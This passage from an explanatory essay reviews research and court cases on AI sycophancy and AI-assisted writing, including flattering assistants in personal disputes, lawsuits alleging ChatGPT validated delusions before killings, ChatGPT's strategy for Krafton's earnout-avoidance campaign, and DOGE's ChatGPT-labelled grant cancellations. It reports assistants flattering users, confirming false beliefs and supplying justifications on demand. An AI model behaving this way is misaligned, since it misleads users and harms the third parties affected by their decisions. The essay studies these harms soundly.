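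Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and explain that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. That is a good reason to leave out a neutral assistant, but it doesn't explain why the study lacked a group that received no advice.

The comparison between the flattering assistant and the more critical one is still useful, because commercial assistants resemble the flattering one. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without special instructions, both endorsed users' actions about as often as the flattering assistant did. So if a user would consult an assistant like these anyway, the experiments give a rough idea of what the other party would gain from a more critical one. They don't show whether the other party would be better off if the user consulted nobody.

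More willingness to apologize isn't always an improvement. Readers had blamed the author in the imagined disputes, but in the live chats the assistant had only the user's account of an ambiguous conflict, and nobody established who was at fault. The critical assistant may therefore have urged some users to apologize when they had done nothing wrong. The researchers also measured intentions immediately after the chat and did not check whether anyone apologized.

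### Three weeks of agreement

After the live chats, participants who had received flattering advice were also 13% more willing to use the same assistant again. Repeated use may change people in ways that a single conversation can't reveal, and Ibrahim and colleagues looked for such changes. They ran five main experiments with 3,075 people between January and April 2026, all using GPT-4o. Their neutral assistant, which drafted a reply as usual and then removed any validating language in a second step, was a better comparison than a critical one.

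The claims about effort and satisfaction in the paper's title come from separate experiments, and only the satisfaction experiment involved repeated use. In the effort experiment, 592 people described a personal situation, named the person they would normally discuss it with, and then had one conversation with a flattering or neutral assistant. Those who used the flattering assistant expected to need more effort to make their confidant understand, by 0.18 standard deviations. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough, by 0.26 standard deviations. Both effects are small. If the effort ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the flattered group would expect more effort than a randomly chosen person from the neutral group about 55% of the time. The researchers measured what people expected from talking to their confidant, and did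 not ask them to have that conversation.

The satisfaction result comes from a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant had either a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where easy approval could do damage, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

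The flattered group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They did not spend less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues think they were less satisfied because they were comparing people with an assistant that seemed to understand them at once, which may have made a friend's attention seem less special. Participants in the neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. In the flattered group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this change statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The researchers could not randomly assign how understood participants felt, though, so something else might have caused both changes.

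The drop in satisfaction warrants caution. The researchers had preregistered it as an exploratory measure, not one of their four main outcomes, and three of those four, including intellectual humility, showed no clear effect of flattery compared with the neutral assistant. The fourth was whether people would rather take a personal problem to the assistant or to someone close to them. The flattered group still preferred people, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale.

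On the other hand, the experiment may underestimate the effect in ordinary use. It lasted only three weeks, a short time in a friendship, and its assistants started each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, while many commercial assistants remember their users. Dana Calacci, who studies AI's social impact at Pennsylvania State University, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

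Two less prominent results may matter more to the other people in a dispute than user satisfaction does. The flattering assistant's advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user than the other assistants' advice, and the flattered users reported stronger intentions to follow the advice they received. Together, these results give a friend reason to worry if the user is asking whether to end the friendship.

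### Friends who give honest advice

Before the three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked people what they wanted from AI and from those close to them. People valued understanding and reassurance much more from a close person than from AI, by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations, but had no clear preference about where they got practical advice. When another group talked to the assistants, the flattering one did better than the neutral one on understanding and reassurance, by 0.54 and 0.73 standard deviations, but had no clear advantage on practical advice. The flattering assistant is therefore an alternative to friends mostly as a source of comfort.

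A friend's advice can be uncomfortable. Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who wrote a commentary on Cheng and colleagues' paper, calls this discomfort "social friction". "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she told Scientific American. A friend might point out that the user started the argument, or remember that the same thing happened last year. An assistant that has only the user's account has less information.

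Suppose Jonas has fallen out with his brother and tells an AI assistant about it before he tells his friend Ana. The assistant says his anger makes sense. He may then feel he has talked about it enough and not call Ana. If he does call, he may expect to need more explaining before she understands, and when she tells him to ring his brother, she may seem unsympathetic by comparison. The experiments found small average shifts consistent with the first two of these reactions, but they didn't test how people react to a friend's honest advice after a flattering chat.

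Ana might not mind, since she may be tired of hearing about the brother, and a calmer Jonas may be easier to talk to. The effects on expected effort and on having talked enough were somewhat larger when the confidant was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner, perhaps because it's harder to avoid discussing a problem with someone you live with.

Offering users a choice of assistant may not help Ana much. When 500 people tried all three kinds of assistant without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice. This result is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that users don't want extra flattery, because the neutral assistant in this test offered no validation at all.

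Both research projects questioned only the users, not the excluded sister or the partner, so we can only infer the effect on those people from what users said they would do. A half-point drop in willingness to apologize might mean that users apologize less often, or that they apologize just as often but a day later. A direct test would recruit couples or pairs of friends, randomly assign one person in each pair a more or less flattering assistant, and then ask the other person whether the quarrel had ended, without telling them which assistant was used. The same design would work for teams, where a colleague could report whether the user had become harder to disagree with.

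### Lawsuits over violence

Several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to violence against someone other than its user. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. In December 2025 her estate sued OpenAI for damages and an order requiring safeguards in ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). The complaint alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg he was "100% right to be alarmed" about being watched and suggested that his mother might be part of a conspiracy (TechBriefly, 2025). Soelberg's own estate filed a separate federal suit, and on April 13, 2026, a judge allowed it to continue alongside the mother's case in state court (Law360, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, 2026). The ruling concerned whether the two cases overlapped too much and did not address whether the allegations were true. Another suit alleges that ChatGPT fueled a North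 Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and gave her a plan for murdering him (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The Connecticut allegations fit sycophancy most closely, because they describe an assistant confirming a false belief about a particular person. But Fortune's account of the complaint describes Soelberg as already mentally unstable, and even a verdict against OpenAI would not show how often validation leads to violence.

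## Decisions by executives and officials that fall on others

The lawsuits over violence still rest on allegations, but in two other cases, judges ruled in 2026 after reviewing internal messages and sworn testimony about how people in power had used ChatGPT. In one, the chief executive of a games company wanted to avoid a payment of up to $250 million. In the other, US officials canceled more than 1,400 humanities grants. Each is a single case, but the records are detailed enough to examine whether ChatGPT agreed or supplied reasons beyond what the evidence warranted, whether the decision would have been the same without it, and who bore the consequences.

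### A contract Krafton regretted

In October 2021, Krafton, a South Korean company best known for the game PUBG, bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that made the underwater survival game Subnautica. Krafton paid $500 million upfront and promised an earnout of up to $250 million, an extra payment that depends on how a business performs after its sale. According to the court's opinion, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, so revenue of about $150 million would trigger the full payment.

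A buyer with this kind of contract can save money by delaying the studio's next game. The sellers had protected themselves against that by keeping the founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the studio's head, Ted Gill, in control of operations, including release dates, for as long as any one of them worked there. Krafton could fire them only for serious misconduct, such as fraud or a felony.

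In May 2025, the studio was preparing to release an early version of Subnautica 2 in August. Krafton's finance team forecast an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. Krafton itself valued the studio at only about $93.5 million. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought the contract was a bad deal, feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover", and began considering firing the three leaders.

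On June 2, Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim that he would probably owe the earnout even if he fired them for cause, and that he would risk a lawsuit and damage to the company's reputation. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger) attributes this warning to Krafton's legal team, but the message quoted in the opinion is Park's. Kim then turned to ChatGPT.

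### A discouraging answer, then a plan

ChatGPT's first known answer was no more encouraging than Park's. Kim told Park that it "starts to answer" that the earnout was difficult to cancel, and he complained that Krafton could "only be dragged around" under such a contract. The phrase "starts to answer" might mean earlier replies had been more hopeful, but nobody can check that now because Kim later deleted the chat, leaving his own report as the main record of it.

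ChatGPT does not seem to have flattered Kim on the legal question. It gave him an unwelcome answer that matched the warning from a colleague who knew the contract, whereas a sycophantic assistant would have found grounds for canceling the earnout.

Kim then asked ChatGPT what Krafton should do if it could not reach a deal with the studio over the earnout. ChatGPT wrote a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which Kim passed to Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy. At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim also set up an internal task force called Project X to either negotiate a deal or take over the studio. Vice Chancellor Will, who decided the case, found that Krafton followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations over the next month.

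| ChatGPT's advice | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Keep repeating that quality and fans' trust come first | Posted a message to fans on the studio's own websites, falsely stating that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again |
| Lock down publishing rights and access to the code | Locked the studio out of its publishing account on Steam, the online store where it planned to sell the game |
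| Prepare material for a legal defense | Sent the founders a letter of demands and collected evidence of Cleveland's work on films |

The lockout led Gill to negotiate, but the talks stalled. On June 27, Yoon wrote to Kim that it might be easier to "just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date." On July 1, Krafton sent all three leaders termination letters and removed them from the studio's board. The only reason the letters gave was that the three intended to release the game too early.

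The law firm Sidley notes in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* that ChatGPT had called the earnout difficult to cancel but "nevertheless provided a strategy to do so as requested". Helping with a doubtful plan isn't sycophancy in itself, but leaving out the most important concern would be, which here was the risk that locking out the studio would breach the contract. The part of the strategy that Will quotes recommends outside consultation but doesn't warn of that risk. That part is only a summary, though, and the rest may have been franker. The surviving record shows that ChatGPT was candid about the contract, but it is uncertain whether it flattered Kim about the campaign.

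### What would have happened without ChatGPT

Kim's motive predated the chats. He had complained about the earnout in May and was considering dismissals before ChatGPT gave its discouraging answer. Krafton executives had also argued at a meeting in late May that the game wasn't ready. Their colleague Thiago Oliveira wrote at the time that he was starting to suspect people wanted "excuses to not pay". So the official reason for the firings didn't come from ChatGPT, although its advice to keep talking about quality fitted that reason well. The quoted summary contains no recommendation to fire anyone.

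Krafton would probably have tried to avoid the payment anyway, but ChatGPT's influence on the method is clearer. ChatGPT suggested the task force and recommended the lockout that kept the studio from releasing the game. A human strategist might have suggested both, but might also have wanted to discuss Park's warning first. With an AI assistant, a user who dislikes an answer can ask for something else.

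In these two cases, an assistant came closest to talking someone out of a bad plan when it told Kim that the earnout was hard to cancel. That did not protect the people at the studio, because Kim could get practical help without accepting the answer.

### What the takeover cost the studio

None of the three leaders took part in Kim's chats. They lost their jobs and their control of the studio, and the August release did not happen. The studio's staff got a part-time chief executive who also ran another Krafton company and had never played one of their games. Some key employees left.

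Fortis Advisors, which represents the studio's former shareholders, sued Krafton. Will ruled on March 16, 2026, that Krafton had breached the contract. The ruling restored Gill as chief executive with power over the release and extended the earnout period by 258 days, the length of time he had been out. It did not restore the founders, who had already stepped back from daily work, because Gill's return was enough to give the sellers back their control.

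The early version of Subnautica 2 came out in May 2026, nine months late, and has sold more than 4 million copies, according to Engadget's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (2026). The two sides settled by July 1, a year after the termination letters, and Gill left again as part of the deal. He said the developers would be "compensated significantly more" than the original contract promised. Everyone at the studio will get a share, including recent hires, according to The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses* (2026). Krafton did not disclose the terms, according to the Korean journalist 문 (2026) in *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*. Some employees may therefore be better off than under the original deal. But the two sides settled before the court had ruled on damages, so no judge has determined how much harm the delay caused.

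### A yes-or-no question about humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities, a US government agency, funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. Outside experts, agency staff and an advisory council normally assess a proposal before the chair decides, and the agency had almost never canceled a grant. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The endowment's staff responded by rating how closely each active grant from the Biden years related to DEI and similar subjects.

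Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, soon took over the review. Neither had administered grants or judged humanities projects. According to the ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), Fox used ChatGPT on the grants that staff had marked "N/A", meaning they had found no connection to DEI. He testified that he wanted to find more grants to terminate.

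Fox gave ChatGPT each project's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual reply of under 120 characters that began with "Yes" or "No", followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither official read the grant applications.

The results included these:

- A project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses counted as DEI because it would shed light on Jewish thought.
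- A history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes counted as DEI too. The explanation merely restated the topic and added "#DEI".
- A project to digitize old books with movable flaps got a "DEI rationale" about "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

### How the prompt produced reasons on demand

Fox's wording made a "Yes" easy to justify. The phrase "at all" covered any connection, however slight, and most work in the humanities is about some group of people. Without a definition of DEI, ChatGPT could count a project as DEI for studying a minority, mentioning inclusion or describing an imbalance of power. Even a person who opposed every DEI program might have thought the Moses project was unrelated to DEI.

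The format made the problem worse. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so unless it reasons before replying, it writes "Yes" or "No" before the explanation, which then has to fit that answer. A 120-character limit also leaves little room to say that a connection is weak or that the description is too short to judge.

Fox was rechecking grants that staff had cleared, so mistakes could only make the list longer. This recheck would not catch grants that staff had wrongly flagged.

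Judge McMahon suspected something close to sycophancy. She wrote that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them to satisfy the user. No expert seems to have tested this inference. It's most plausible if Fox put many descriptions into one conversation, where the pattern would have been visible. A new chat for each grant would have contained only one description and one leading question.

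The question's wording alone could explain many of the answers. Even a non-sycophantic model might say that a project on Black newspapers relates "at all" to diversity. The wording doesn't explain the plastics answer as well, but that might have been an ordinary error. Researchers could separate these explanations with the same kind of check as in the paired quarrels, by also asking ChatGPT whether each project is unrelated to DEI and counting how often it answers "Yes" to both questions.

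### When the answer hardly matters

ChatGPT's answer probably made no difference for most of the grants. On March 12, 2025, the day he first met the agency's leaders, Cavanaugh sent them a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants with about $322 million unspent. Michael McDonald, then the agency's acting chair, testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". Adam Wolfson, another senior official, testified that the DOGE officials made clear they also wanted to cut grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities.

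The final lists marked each grant "Yes" or "No" for DEI. On April 1, McDonald asked Fox to spare any project whose "DEI rationale" showed it had no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived. A more careful assistant would therefore have saved few grants unless the officials had been willing to act on its answers.

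McDonald was in a similar position to the director who read Marta's memo, because he received the explanations without knowing that ChatGPT had written them. He later testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. Unlike the director, he wasn't persuaded and objected to some of the cancellations, but the officials overruled him. DOGE staff typed his name at the bottom of the notices that then went out.

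The people who lost the money could not dispute ChatGPT's reasoning, because the standard notice did not include it. The notice said the agency was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, lost a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft four weeks before it was due to start. According to her complaint, the agency had required her to take a year's leave from her job. Lee Jasperse, a teaching fellow, lost a $30,000 fellowship after turning down other major assignments.

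### Changing a decision and justifying one

An assistant can change a decision, leading the user to choose differently than they would have without it, or justify one the user has already made by supplying reasons, wording or a plan. In the grants case, it mostly justified the decision. Krafton's case is mixed, because Kim already wanted to avoid the payment but took much of his method from ChatGPT.

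A franker assistant could protect the people affected by a decision if flattery would otherwise change it. It would protect them less if the user only wants a justification, since the user can ignore the answer or rephrase the question. Kim moved on from a discouraging answer, and the DOGE officials would not spare grants even where the explanation showed no link to DEI.

A justification can still do harm by making a decision look more careful than it was. A spreadsheet with a separate explanation for every grant looks like the product of individual review. Having AI write the reasons also saves work. If a person needed ten minutes to read each description and write a reason, a thousand grants would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks. The first notices went out less than three weeks after the officials' first meeting with the agency. Writing the reasons themselves might have slowed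 the officials down or made them notice how poor the reasons were. But they could also have canceled the grants without individual reasons, as the standard notices in effect did.

### Who answers for the tool's output

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. Judge McMahon rejected this argument on May 7, 2026, holding that there was "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT" (quoted by SDNY Blog). DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and nobody had meaningfully checked whether ChatGPT's explanations made sense.

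She ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had to reinstate the grants and could not spend the money, more than $100 million, on anything else, according to the law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026). The firm calls the decision an important precedent. Other courts may find it persuasive, but a federal trial judge's ruling doesn't bind them.

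In the Krafton case, Will treated the campaign as the company's own, regardless of who had drafted the plan. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026) explains that Kim's chats counted against Krafton because they helped show that it had fired the three leaders for financial reasons, not the reasons it gave. Sidley adds that legal privilege did not protect the chats because Kim had not obtained the advice through a lawyer.

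This approach lets people harmed by such decisions hold the company or agency responsible without proving why the model answered as it did. Neither court had to decide whether an AI developer owes anything to people harmed by its users' decisions, because OpenAI was not a defendant in either case. That question is at issue in the lawsuits over violence.

### Why court cases can't show how common this is

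A decision usually reaches court only if it goes ahead, hurts someone with enough money or support to sue, and doesn't lead to an early settlement. Suppose ten executives ask an assistant how to escape a contract, and it persuades nine of them to honor theirs. Only the tenth is likely to end up in court, so a judge would see that failure but not the nine breaches the assistant prevented.

Smaller harms are also likely to be missing. Three executives with a claim to part of a $250 million payment can afford a long lawsuit, but a tenant who calls Marta's helpline after hours may never learn that an assistant played a part in closing it.

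Even when a case reaches court, the AI's role may stay hidden. The government first gave McMahon 27 documents about the grants, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. Its role became known only after she ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more. Kim had deleted at least one relevant chat, and the court learned what it contained because he had complained to a colleague about the answer.

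*Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You*, by the law firm Alston & Bird, describes a growing list of cases in which chatbot records have become evidence against users. Assistants might be causing more bad decisions, but the list would also grow if more people used them or more lawyers asked for the logs. To estimate how often assistants lead to harmful decisions, researchers would need a sample of consultations chosen before anyone knew how they turned out, including some where the user then dropped the plan.

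## What readers infer from AI-assisted writing

Michael McDonald read the reasons for canceling humanities grants without knowing that ChatGPT had written them. People who read emails, memos and opinion pieces often don't know when AI wrote them either, and they use the text to judge whoever signed it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, tested how an AI assistant changes those judgments. Their readers saw only text that the assistant's users had approved.

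### The same writers, with and without help

In the summer of 2025, 1,501 UK adults each rated their agreement with three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, from 0 to 100. For each proposal, they also listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph for them, using only the rating, only the bullet points or only their own paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose between it and their own.

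Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases.

A separate group of 10,017 readers rated both versions on 29 attributes, from the text's clarity to the writer's likely income. Nobody told them AI was involved. The main analysis left out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, since those writers would probably not have sent the AI's version. Including these cases did not change the overall result.

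Distortion is the difference between how readers perceive a writer from AI-assisted text and from the writer's own text. Röttger and colleagues found distortion on all 29 attributes they measured. On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 22.7 points more informative and their writers 9.5 points more optimistic, 7.4 points more confident and 4.3 points more extreme in their opinions. The writers also seemed friendlier, less angry and much better educated.

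Some of this is just better writing, since a paragraph with more facts is more informative, whoever supplied them. But overall, AI assistance made readers' impressions of the writers less accurate, as measured against what the writers had reported about themselves. It may still have given a truer picture of some writers, because people who write clumsily may sound less sure than they are. About half of those who preferred the AI's paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

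Distortion was smaller when the model had seen more of the writer's own prose. On attributes scored from 0 to 100, the average shift was about 10 points when the model had only a rating or bullet points, and roughly half that when it had a full paragraph to revise. The three models distorted by nearly the same amount, so the effect doesn't seem to come from one company's design choices.

This experiment varied AI assistance, not sycophancy. Whether writers seem better educated has little to do with whose side the assistant takes. The rise in extremity could mean that the assistant pushed writers further in the direction they already leaned, as a sycophantic one would, but an assistant that writes forceful prose for everybody would have the same effect. To separate these two explanations, researchers would have to give the same writers a more and a less sycophantic assistant and show both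 sets of texts to readers.

Most writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme, yet they approved text that did, and warnings did not make them edit more. Nothing depended on the paragraphs, so the writers had little reason to be careful, and people may edit differently at work. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) looked at medical notes that software drafted and clinicians revised. In the passages they replaced, clinicians removed 6,990 expressions of uncertainty and added 10,381, making the notes more cautious overall. These counts cover only text that clinicians changed, so they can't show how many overconfident sentences clinicians left alone.

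### How a writer's doubts get lost

Readers rated AI-assisted writers as more confident on average, and the ratings also varied less. The standard deviation fell from 24.1 points for the writers' own paragraphs to 20.5 for the AI-assisted ones. This is probably because an assistant uses much the same assured tone for everyone, which would change little for people who already write that way and a lot for people full of doubts. In many cases, the model's input also didn't include those doubts, since a list of reasons doesn't show how long the writer hesitated over them.

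Changing very few words can alter how certain a sentence sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) includes scientific sentences that language models rewrote to sound less certain, for example by replacing "is" with "may". These rewrites generally took two to six word changes. Removing doubt can be just as easy, and a reader who sees only the final version can't tell that a "may" was removed.

As a result, readers can learn less about a writer from how confident the writing sounds. Suppose readers would rate Marta's unassisted memo about the helpline 40 out of 100 for confidence, and a colleague's unassisted memo about another plan 70. If assistants add 18 points to Marta's score and 3 to the colleague's, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15. Their director might have used that gap to decide which plan to question first. The 18 points don't include any extra confidence Marta gained from the chat.

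### Trust and persuasion

In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues tested whether such texts also change what readers do and think. For the trust study, 802 new readers each saw four of the paragraphs. For each, they received 20 pence and decided how much to give its author. The researchers told them that the author would get three times that amount and could return some of it. For the persuasion study, 7,996 other readers rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it.

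The table shows how much more the AI-assisted paragraphs achieved than paragraphs the same people had written themselves.

| Effect of AI assistance | Pairs with little distortion | Pairs with much distortion | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money given to the author, out of 20p | +0.58p | +2.49p | +1.56p |
| Extra movement toward the paragraph's position, in points out of 100 | None detectable | +2.87 | +1.41 |

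Both advantages were small on average. The extra 1.56p is about 8% of the money at stake, and few people would switch sides because of 1.41 points. Still, a single memo or article can have many readers. The researchers measured opinions right after reading, so the shift may not have lasted.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that distortion, rather than AI assistance as such, causes the effects. That is plausible, but they did not assign distortion at random. They picked the 200 pairs of paragraphs with the most distortion and the 200 with the least. A pair could rank high because the assistant had turned a weak paragraph into a good one, and a better argument should persuade more people. Because of this selection, the figures in the last column also average two extremes and don't describe a typical text.

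The trust study also does not show that readers were wrong to place extra trust in these writers. The researchers paid every reader by a fixed formula, so they never saw what the writers would have chosen to send back.

All five of the team's studies used UK adults, and the texts were short political paragraphs by strangers. A director who has worked with Marta for years knows a lot about her from other sources and may pay less attention to her tone, but a tenant who gets a letter from the helpline can judge the writer only from that letter.

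### How an assistant's ideas enter a text

Readers can also misjudge which ideas matter to a writer. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how an assistant's ideas end up in a text that its author considers their own. They asked 19 people to write a short piece on whether social media is good for society. Whenever a writer paused, an autocomplete tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, suggested how to continue. The researchers had instructed the tool to argue either for or against social media. They then interviewed each writer while replaying the writing session on screen.

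The AI's suggestions often appeared while people were still working out what to say. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one participant said. Writers considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of asking themselves what they thought. Many accepted anything they didn't disagree with, then shortened it or added an example from their own lives. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing.

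One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several suggested criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion but then argued against it in their next sentences, so it still determined what they wrote about. Writers mostly felt in control because they could delete anything, but they couldn't consider ideas that neither they nor the assistant had brought up.

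Records of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment fit these accounts. People with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, presumably because reading suggestions took up much of the time they saved on typing. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of covering it. In the words they typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

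Some of that link probably comes from writers influencing the suggestions, since someone who has started a sentence about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. Comparing the experimental groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favorable one wrote more about global connections. A reader comparing an essay from each group would reasonably assume that the writers had different worries, but the assistants caused part of the difference.

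The tool promoted one fixed opinion whatever the user thought, so it was nearly the opposite of a sycophantic assistant. Bhat and colleagues made it opinionated on purpose so that its influence would be easy to see, and ordinary assistants may steer people less. Chat programs also don't step in whenever the user pauses. But if people accept suggestions because they agree with them, they probably resist a sycophantic assistant even less, because its suggestions already suit them. Marta's director would then mistake the assistant's list of savings for her own account of what matters.

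### A reader with old habits

A reader who understands every memo correctly can still misjudge the plans by assuming that strong memos indicate good plans as reliably as they used to. In an invented example, Marta's director receives 100 plans a year, half of them good. Before assistants, 80% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones came with strong memos. Assistants help people with bad plans more, raising those rates to 90% and 60%.

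| | Before assistants | With assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans with a strong memo | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Bad plans with a strong memo | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| All strong memos | 50 | 75 |
| Chance that a strong memo belongs to a good plan | 80% | 60% |

A director who hasn't adjusted still believes that a plan with a strong memo has an 80% chance of being good. If he approves every such plan, he now approves 45 good plans instead of 40, but 30 bad ones instead of 10. He won't notice the change from how plans with weak memos turn out, because 20% of them are still good (5 of 25 now, 10 of 50 before).

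Help with prose is enough to produce these numbers, even without flattery. Sycophancy could make them worse, because a frank assistant might persuade some people to drop or repair a bad plan before the director saw it, while a flattering one would just help them write a strong memo for it.

*Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) uses a mathematical model to make a similar argument about academic journals. In the model, reviewers who are somewhat too impressed by polished writing do little harm as long as such writing takes a lot of work to produce. Once it becomes easy to produce, the same reviewers can turn a useful journal into a harmful one without changing their behavior.

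Some evidence suggests that real readers had not adjusted by late 2024. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 US adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note or an application for a nanny job. ChatGPT had written all of them, but the researchers told different groups different things about the emails. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence, which were combined into a score where zero is the average across all participants.

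| What participants learned about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.43 |
| Alex wrote it without AI | +0.39 |
| Alex might have used AI | +0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Participants who weren't told whether Alex had used AI thought as highly of Alex as those who believed Alex had written every word. Yet 46% of participants had used AI for a message to someone else in the previous two weeks.

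Those who heard that Alex might have used AI lowered their opinion only modestly. Zhu and Molnar work out how likely they must have thought it, assuming that an uncertain reader averages the two possible impressions by their probability:

p = (uncertain − human) ÷ (AI − human) = (0.13 − 0.39) ÷ (−0.94 − 0.39)

The answer is 19.4%. The 46% figure doesn't establish Zhu and Molnar's view that the resulting impressions are too positive. Someone who used AI for one message in two weeks may have written fifty others alone, so the share of AI-written messages could have been well below 19%. The group that learned nothing made no visible allowance for AI, which is better evidence of old habits. But that was two years ago, and readers may be warier now.

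### When readers do adjust

If the invented director learns the new rates, he will correctly give a strong memo a 60% chance of describing a good plan. This hurts an honest employee who has a good plan, is confident in it for good reasons and writes a strong memo by herself, because he would have given the same memo an 80% chance before.

That can decide whether her plan goes ahead. Suppose a bad plan costs the city three times as much as a good plan gains it. Then the director should approve a plan only if it has more than a 75% chance of being good. Counting each good plan as a gain of 1, the year's results are:

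- Before assistants, 40 good plans and 10 bad ones bring a net gain of 10.
- With assistants and an unadjusted director, 45 good plans and 30 bad ones bring a net loss of 45.
- With assistants and an adjusted director, no memo is convincing enough, so he approves nothing and the result is zero.

The director who adjusts for AI-assisted memos avoids a large loss but approves none of the 50 good plans. The honest employee loses out because of memos that other people's assistants wrote.

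She could try to stand out with an even better memo. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models this response with workers who want to prove their ability and employers who can't tell bought AI output from the workers' own. When less able workers buy output, they raise the standard that more able workers must reach to stay ahead. The most able buy nothing, and employers still learn who is able. But unless AI is very cheap, the most able work harder than they did before it existed.

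Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, shows that a weaker applicant with AI can sometimes improve a letter with less effort than a stronger applicant who writes by hand. Readers then can't tell from a slightly better letter which applicant is stronger. The stronger applicant would need to write a far better letter, and may decide that it isn't worth the effort. If so, both send similar letters and the reader judges them alike. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) simulated a freelance job market in which written applications no longer revealed ability, and found that employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often.

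In these models, readers know how common AI help is and discount every text accordingly. Real readers may instead try to guess which texts came from an assistant. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed summaries of research papers to 69 people with a background in machine learning. The papers' own authors had written some of the summaries, and a small Llama model had written or edited the others. The participants couldn't reliably tell them apart, but their beliefs about AI use still influenced their ratings, so a wrong guess can count against someone who didn't use AI.

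Book buyers make similar guesses even without a label. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), reviewers who suspect AI authorship also tend to complain of shallow content and poor writing. It's unclear whether the poor writing raised the suspicion or the suspicion made the writing seem worse. Either way, readers may wrongly suspect a person who writes formulaically and fail to notice well-edited AI text.

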